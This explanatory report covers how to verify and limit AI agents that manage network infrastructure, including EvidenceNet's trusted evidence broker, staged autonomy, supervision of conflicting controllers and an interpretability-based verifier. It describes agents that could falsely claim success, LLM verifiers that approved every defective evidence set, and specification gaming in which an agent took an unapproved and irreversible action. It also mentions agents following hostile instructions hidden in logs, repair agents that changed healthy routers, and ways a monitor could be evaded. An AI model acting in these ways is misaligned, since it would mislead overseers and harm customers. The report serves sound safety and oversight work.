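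In EvidenceNet, the operator writes a completion contract before the work starts, so that agents can't declare their own success. The contract lists the observations needed to establish that the network does what it should. Each entry specifies the router to query, the exact command to run, the result that counts as success and how recent that result must be. For the connection between A and B, the contract requires an observation from each end.

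After the agents have made their changes, trusted software called the broker obtains these observations. It stores each result with its source, the command and a number called the epoch, which rises by one after every successful configuration command anywhere in the network. An agent can't create or edit these records. EvidenceNet then accepts the task as complete only if

C ∧ X ∧ V ∧ (B ∧ F ∧ Q ∧ S for every observation)

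where ∧ means "and". The letters stand for these conditions:

- **C:** the broker has a usable record for every entry in the contract.
- **X:** records that should match do match, for example the same label on a route at two routers.
- **B:** the record comes from the right router and command, and nobody has swapped it.
- **F:** it is current.
- **Q:** it shows the required result.
- **S and V:** a separate language model, the verifier agent, accepts each observation and the result as a whole.

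Suppose the broker checks A and B at epoch 12 and both report a working connection. If an agent then changes router C, the epoch becomes 13 and the broker must check A and B again, even if the change at C didn't affect them, because the system doesn't determine whether it did. A failed fixed check also overrides the verifier agent, so a persuasive explanation can't get the failed record accepted.

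### What EvidenceNet's tests found

Zhang and colleagues tested EvidenceNet on small emulated networks. They first replayed 45 command sequences that agents had produced. A separate evaluator judged that 32 of them led to a working network, and EvidenceNet accepted exactly those 32. A system given only the commands and the routers' immediate replies accepted none because it had no evidence about the network's final state. The comparison shows the value of inspecting the network after a change, but it would be a weak test of one checking method against another.

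The next experiment tampered with the evidence. One alternative judged only whether the observations looked satisfactory, and ignored where and when they had been made. Each row covers nine cases:

| Evidence | Did the network work? | Accepted on content alone | Accepted by EvidenceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and correctly sourced | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| From the wrong router | Yes | 9 | 0 |
| Swapped for another record | Yes | 9 | 0 |
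| Out of date after a new fault | No | 9 | 0 |
| Current after a new fault | No | 0 | 0 |

The network was working in 18 of EvidenceNet's 27 additional rejections. EvidenceNet rejected those claims because the evidence didn't support them, and collecting the observations again would settle each case. The nine cases with outdated evidence are the dangerous ones, because the content-only method declared a broken network repaired.

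The verifier agent made no difference in this experiment, since the fixed checks alone gave the same decisions. Zhang and colleagues then tested it separately on 24 sets of evidence with defects that the fixed checks didn't cover, such as an observation that a later one contradicted. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 every time they were asked. A short program rejected all 24, as expected, since the team had written its rules for exactly these defects. The models' failure is still a strong reason not to rely on one agent to approve another's work, at least with models of this size.

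The records were more useful for repair. The team introduced three faults, including the wrong neighbour number from the earlier example, and tested each several times. All nine runs failed without a repair attempt, and all nine succeeded when agents received the failed observations and one chance to fix the problem. Every repair sent commands to all three routers, although only one was faulty. On a live network, these unnecessary changes could introduce mistakes on healthy routers, and EvidenceNet cannot undo changes automatically.

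EvidenceNet also depends on a complete contract. If the operator forgets to require that the backup connection works, the system can accept a network without a working backup. Proofs about Aurora have the same limit, since they cover only the properties written down. The design assumes that routers report their state accurately, and it can't detect changes made outside its tools. Zhang and colleagues tested six tasks with one router per agent, so it is unknown how well the method would work with thousands of routers and several changes at once.

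### Incidents

Press reports in early 2026 linked an interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 to an AI coding agent. Amazon replied that access settings were at fault. Both explanations can be true, since the agent may have made a poor decision that overly broad permissions allowed it to carry out. An engineer with the same access might have made the same decision. To divide the blame, outsiders would need to know what commands the agent ran, what permissions it had and who approved the change. The dispute concerns a coding agent, so it is weak evidence of how often agents built for networks fail.

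The outages of November 2026 are weaker evidence still. Systems at Microsoft, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and other organizations failed within days of one another. In *Eight outages in six days*, Nandlall (2026) raises three possible causes: a coordinated attack, faster software changes and a long-overlooked problem. AI-written code could partly explain the faster changes, but nobody appears to have established a link between these outages and AI. Misconfigurations took down large networks before companies gave agents access to them. Asadli and colleagues cite Meta's outage of October 2021 as an example.

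## How much authority to give an AI agent over infrastructure

Operators deciding what an AI agent may do to a network can draw on more than ten years of experience with learned controllers. That experience applies only as far as agents resemble those controllers. The two share important weaknesses, but agents take a different kind of action, and some methods that made controllers safer work less well for agents.

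### How far the comparison holds

Controllers and agents often work in conditions that differ from their training. Gelato learned from data recorded from Puffer's viewers, and its video stalled far more for viewers elsewhere. A language model learns about networks largely from text, and researchers test agents mostly on small emulated networks. Neither the text nor the tests prepare an agent for a network full of undocumented changes, like the retailer's network in EMA's interviews.

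Learned controllers and AI agents also both pursue goals that only approximate what people want. Pensieve's reward could favor a stall over a drop in quality, even if viewers preferred the drop. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, calls such behavior specification gaming, which means achieving an objective through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intention. A network agent told to clear an alarm could do the same by switching the alarm off.

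Averages can hide failures, such as the extra stalls that Facebook's linear formula caused in bad sessions and the tasks that NetConfArena's best agent left incomplete despite passing almost every individual test.

An AI agent's actions are more varied than a congestion controller's and often harder to undo. A congestion controller picks one number many times a second, from a range that engineers can fix in advance. Orca, for example, can use at most four times the window Cubic proposes. After a bad choice, the controller can choose again within a fraction of a second, using new measurements. An agent may make only a few changes a day, but one might delete a route and the next might restart a router or change who has access to it. A bad change usually stays in place until somebody notices, and some effects are permanent, such as the loss of the only copy of a configuration.

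Agents can also do things that learned controllers can't. An engineer can tell an agent not to touch the main routers before midnight, whereas Pensieve would need retraining or an added rule. An agent can give its reasons, check a suspicion with a second tool or ask for help. But it may misread an instruction or follow a hostile one hidden in a log, and the reasons it gives may not be what caused its action. Access controls enforced by ordinary software limit what an agent can do even when it doesn't follow its instructions.

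### Which methods of assurance carry over

| Method | Learned controller | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Measures small gains over millions of sessions | Measures average speed and success, but has too few cases to rule out rare disasters |
| Proof | Covers a small neural network | Covers the proposed change, not the language model |
| Worst-case search | Varies a few numbers, such as bandwidth and delay | Has to vary faults, alarms and text in a copy of the network |
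| Fallback | A heuristic makes the next decision | An engineer takes over, but has to deal with changes already made |

The number of incidents limits what an A/B test can show. Alibaba's engineers investigate about 202 a week. At that rate, an operator could randomly assign half of them to an agent and might learn within months whether it was faster than the engineers. Confirming that the agent meets operators' usual safety standard would require 300,000 cases without damage, which would take more than 28 years to collect even if the agent handled every incident. The operator would have replaced the language model many times by then. The two groups of incidents can also affect each other, because a bad route from one incident may cause the next.

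Formal verification works for the configurations an agent proposes, because a verifier can check a configuration no matter who wrote it. It doesn't cover the agent's other actions, such as restarting a router in the middle of the day.

Regret is still a useful score when searching for an agent's worst cases. A program could generate faults, let two agents attempt the same repair, and keep the cases in which one did much worse than the other. This search would be harder than REGUARD's, which had to vary only a few numbers. An agent also reads alarms, logs and messages, which can vary in far more ways. Each trial takes minutes, and the same agent may respond differently the next time. A search that finds no bad cases is therefore even weaker evidence of reliability for an agent than for a controller.

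Falling back is easy for video because BBA needs only the current buffer level. It is harder when an agent fails halfway through a repair, because the agent may have changed three routers out of five, and the engineer who takes over has to find out which. The agent may also have cut its own connection to a router. Some routers protect against this by restoring the previous configuration unless someone confirms the new one within a few minutes.

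### Authority in stages

Government agencies mostly recommend starting small. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published in May with agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, covers agents in critical infrastructure and defence. In its summary of the guidance, the directorate recommends deploying agents incrementally and limiting them to low-risk tasks. In July 2026 it added that organisations should begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope.

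An agent might first read logs and suggest causes of faults, then draft changes for engineers to approve. Later it could make a few kinds of reversible change by itself on equipment that serves few customers. A good record at one stage is only partial evidence for the next, because an agent that can find a faulty router may not be able to repair it. Before widening the agent's authority, an operator could have it propose repairs without applying them, and compare its proposals with what engineers did. Changing the agent's language model or tools makes its existing record weaker evidence, much as retraining Aurora invalidates a proof about it.

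Telecom companies describe their progress toward autonomous networks with a six-level scale from TM Forum, an industry association. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* describes Level 0 as manual operation with assisted monitoring and Level 5 as a fully autonomous network. At Level 3, according to a TM Forum report distributed by the equipment maker Nokia, machines help people make decisions but still rely on human oversight. At Level 4, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained*, the system observes the network, analyses problems, decides what to do and does it, while people still set the objective. At Level 5, the system also sets its own objectives.

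In May 2026 TM Forum placed the industry between autonomy levels 1.5 and 2.1, according to ovr.news' *TM Forum Tracks Telco Network Autonomy* (2026). China Mobile was ahead of most, with autonomous fault management in regions serving 660 million subscribers. The earlier report that Nokia distributes put most operators between levels 2 and 3. Networks have probably not become less autonomous since then. The earlier figure may be higher because operators rated themselves generously, as that report notes that there had been no standard way to measure progress.

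The scale describes who does the work, not how well it is done. An agent that resets office WiFi and one that reroutes a country's traffic could both count as Level 4, although a mistake by the second would be far worse. Operators therefore need separate limits for each kind of action.

### Limiting the damage from one mistake

In its July advice, the Australian Signals Directorate also recommends giving an agent only the permissions its approved tasks require, monitoring it continuously, and having a person approve high-impact actions. An agent with limited permissions could still make a permitted change on every router at once. An operator can prevent that by capping the share of customers that one change may affect, as AWS capped how much capacity a load balancer may remove. The cap also needs a waiting period between changes, because an agent that may change 1% of the network at a time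 could otherwise change all of it in 100 quick steps.

Someone also has to check that a change worked. Kindiger (2026), who works for the vendor Droma, considers verified service outcomes key to giving AI more authority in *Beyond self-healing*. *The Agentic Network* (Kinney, 2026) reports that Cisco emphasizes network visibility, confidence scores and human validation. Both companies sell to operators that want more autonomy, but checking outcomes is sensible regardless. A confidence score is weaker evidence than an observed result, because an agent can be confident and wrong. EvidenceNet's trusted broker shows how to collect such observations without relying on the agents' own reports.

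Operators need a fallback in case the check fails. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, recommends a failsafe that returns control to conventional automation or to people, and deciding in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger it. The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails. Engineers therefore have to practise manual operation regularly so that they can take over.

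An AI agent's access to infrastructure matters as much as its skill. During Meta's outage of October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected the company's data centres. The outage also disabled tools engineers would normally have used to fix it, so some had to travel to the equipment.

### When two good decisions conflict

Even an approved action can become wrong before anyone carries it out. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, September 2026) reviewed ways of supervising AI systems while they run and found no general method for supervising several systems that share a network.

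In one example, a controller in a mobile network detects little traffic and switches off a carrier, a band of radio frequencies that phones use, to save energy. Meanwhile, another controller predicts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they could leave customers without service.

Belter and Głąbowski propose storing every decision, d, with the conditions that justified it:

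d = (a, α, δ)

Here a is the action, α is the set of assumptions behind it, such as "traffic stays low", and δ lists what it depends on, including the actions of other controllers. The decision is valid at time t only if

State(t) ⊨ α ∧ Dependencies(t) ≈ δ

which means that the network still satisfies the assumptions and that nothing relevant has changed too much. A supervising program checks this before the action takes effect and again when conditions change. It can then do one of five things:

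- **Accept** the action.
- **Modify** it, for example by reducing the carrier's power instead of switching it off.
- **Delay** it until the conflict has passed.
- **Reject** it.
- **Roll back** an action that has already taken effect.

The choice depends on which controller has priority, how serious the harm would be, and whether anyone can reverse the action. Keeping customers connected would usually take priority over saving energy. Before the program allows an action that can't simply be reversed, such as moving a running service to another site, it should have a plan to compensate for the effects.

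Language models and neural networks don't list their assumptions. The supervising program would have to assemble a list from the operator's rules, a snapshot of the network at the time of the decision, tools that estimate which inputs mattered, and past results. If the list is incomplete, the program can treat a decision as valid only while the relevant network conditions still match the snapshot. On a busy network, this could block many harmless actions.

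Time is another constraint. Some control loops in mobile networks take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second, far too fast for a person to approve each decision, and the checks have to fit into what remains:

T_assurance ≤ T_control − T_decision − T_enforcement

If a control loop takes 100 milliseconds, with 60 for making the decision and 20 for carrying it out, 20 milliseconds remain for checks. Twenty controllers form 190 pairs that might conflict, so the program would check only pairs whose controllers share resources and leave deeper analysis for later.

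Belter and Głąbowski have not tested this design, but an operator could easily adopt part of it for agents by letting approvals expire after a few minutes, or as soon as anyone changes the same equipment. If an engineer approves a repair at 2:00 and the agent applies it at 2:20, another change may have made it harmful in between.

### A verifier that can block but not act

Checking the result catches a bad action after it has happened. *Can We Trust AI in 6G?* (Jiang, Huang and Wang, July 2026) proposes checking how a language model reached its decision before the network carries it out. The paper's verification agent can block a decision, but it can't make one or configure anything.

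They applied the idea to handovers, in which a phone moves from one cell of a mobile network to another. A common rule in the standard triggers a handover when the neighbouring cell's signal is stronger than the current one by a set margin. The method has three steps:

1. A second trained model splits the language model's internal activity into features. A short program determines whether the standard's condition holds in each of many test cases, and statistics show which features are active when it does.
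2. The researchers switch those features off. If the model's handover decisions get much worse than after switching off random features, the decisions depend on them.
3. During operation, the verification agent checks each decision. If the condition holds but its features are inactive, the model may have reached its answer through a shortcut. The agent blocks the decision, and the network uses the standard's ordinary rule instead.

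In a test with a small model, switching off the 58 handover features reduced accuracy on handover tasks from 96% to 0%. Accuracy on other tasks fell by 8.5 percentage points, while switching off random features changed either result by less than 2 points. This is good evidence that the model used the handover features. But understanding how the model decides doesn't make it fit to run a network, since it answered only 59.2% of all test questions correctly.

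Because the verification agent can only block, a false alarm loses at most the benefit the model would have brought. This arrangement is better than asking one language model for its opinion of another's work, which failed in EvidenceNet's tests. Blocking is safe here because a standard rule is always ready to take over, but blocking an agent that is repairing a fault may leave customers offline until an engineer arrives.

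The method also works only on language models whose internal activity the operator can read, which excludes most commercial models rented over the Internet. Jiang and colleagues note that it doesn't work for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They used recorded signalling, not a live network, and don't yet know how often a blocked decision would have been wrong. An attacker who knew the features could keep them active while the model decided on some other basis.

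### The case for letting agents act

Keeping agents away from a network doesn't make it safe, because people cause outages too. Waiting for someone to approve a repair also keeps customers offline longer. Attacks make a fast response more important. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), attackers now build AI models into their tools to automate reconnaissance and develop attacks faster.

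Requiring approval reduces expected harm only if

p × q × H > D

where p is the chance that the agent's action is wrong, q is the share of wrong actions that the approver stops, H is the harm from a wrong action and D is the cost of waiting. Suppose a fault affects 200 customers and approval takes 10 minutes, so waiting costs 2,000 customer-minutes. Suppose also that the agent is wrong 4.5% of the time, as often as BiAn's first choice was, and that the approver stops half of its mistakes. If a wrong action would disconnect another 200 customers for 30 minutes, approval prevents an average of only 135 customer-minutes of harm, and the agent should act alone. If it would disconnect 100,000 customers, approval prevents 67,500, and waiting is clearly worthwhile.

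This is a reason to limit how much each change can affect, because smaller changes need less supervision. The calculation also assumes that the approver pays attention. An engineer who receives 100 requests in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, and after weeks of correct proposals may start approving requests without reading them. Then q falls towards zero, and approval adds delay without preventing mistakes. An operator could measure q by occasionally inserting a wrong proposal and recording whether anyone stops it. Sending engineers only the high-impact requests would give them more time for each.

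For very fast faults, the realistic alternative to an agent is often a fixed rule, like those that already resolve most of Alibaba's network anomalies. Engineers can test such rules thoroughly in advance, so an operator can use agents to write and improve them without letting the agents act during an emergency.

### Existing rules

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes Internet standards, has guidance for new congestion-control algorithms. Duke and Fairhurst, in *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, the guidance of March 2025 also known as RFC 9743, don't treat learned algorithms separately. Several of their criteria nevertheless match known weaknesses of learned senders:

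- An algorithm must cope with sudden changes in the path, which misled Orca and Astraea.
- It should slow down under heavy loss, which one version of Aurora didn't always do.
- Its developers must test it against standard algorithms and assess whether it could starve other traffic.
- Its specification must name environments where the IETF doesn't recommend it, which for a learned sender might be everything outside its training range.

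Under IETF guidance on congestion control, experimental algorithms should not be the default, and operators should use them only where they measure the effects and can switch the algorithms off. Requiring measurement and an off switch would also suit AI agents. However, the guidance sets no numerical limits, and the IETF cannot stop a company from deploying an algorithm. Cubic was widespread long before it became a proposed standard in 2023, and Google deployed BBR although its first version caused persistent packet loss when several transfers shared a short queue.

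*Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services* (Philip, Seshan and colleagues) proposes that companies document their efforts to share links fairly. Each company would publish or keep on file a goal and a minimum standard, a record of regular tests, and a deadline for fixing violations. For example, it might promise to leave other traffic at least 25% of its fair share and to fix any reproducible violation within 180 days. An audit can't guarantee fairness, but it helps to distinguish an honest mistake from neglect. In one experiment, a BBR transfer kept 40% of a link while 16 Cubic transfers got less than 4% each. Google later revised the algorithm. The file-sharing service Mega often left competing services less than 10% of their fair share, and its operator had not fixed the problem.

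These examples involve ordinary algorithms, but the same audit could cover a learned sender. For an agent, the minimum standard might limit how many customers a single change can disconnect, and the deadline would have to be minutes rather than months.

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is stricter. It covers operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as dams and power plants, and concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. Safety here means physical safety, so the warning doesn't directly apply to an agent that adjusts Internet routes. More generally, the agencies recommend first considering whether an established technology would do the job, testing AI on separate equipment, and logging its actions under its own identity. They also prefer sending data out to the AI over giving it permanent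 access to the control network.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it may not cover most network agents. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Its recitals give the example of a fire-alarm control system in a cloud computing centre. An agent that could disable such a system might count as high-risk, while one that only diagnoses slow connections probably would not. High-risk systems must keep logs and let people oversee and stop them.

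These obligations do not apply yet. Amendments now in force moved the start date for this group of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper lists critical infrastructure among the areas affected, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same date.
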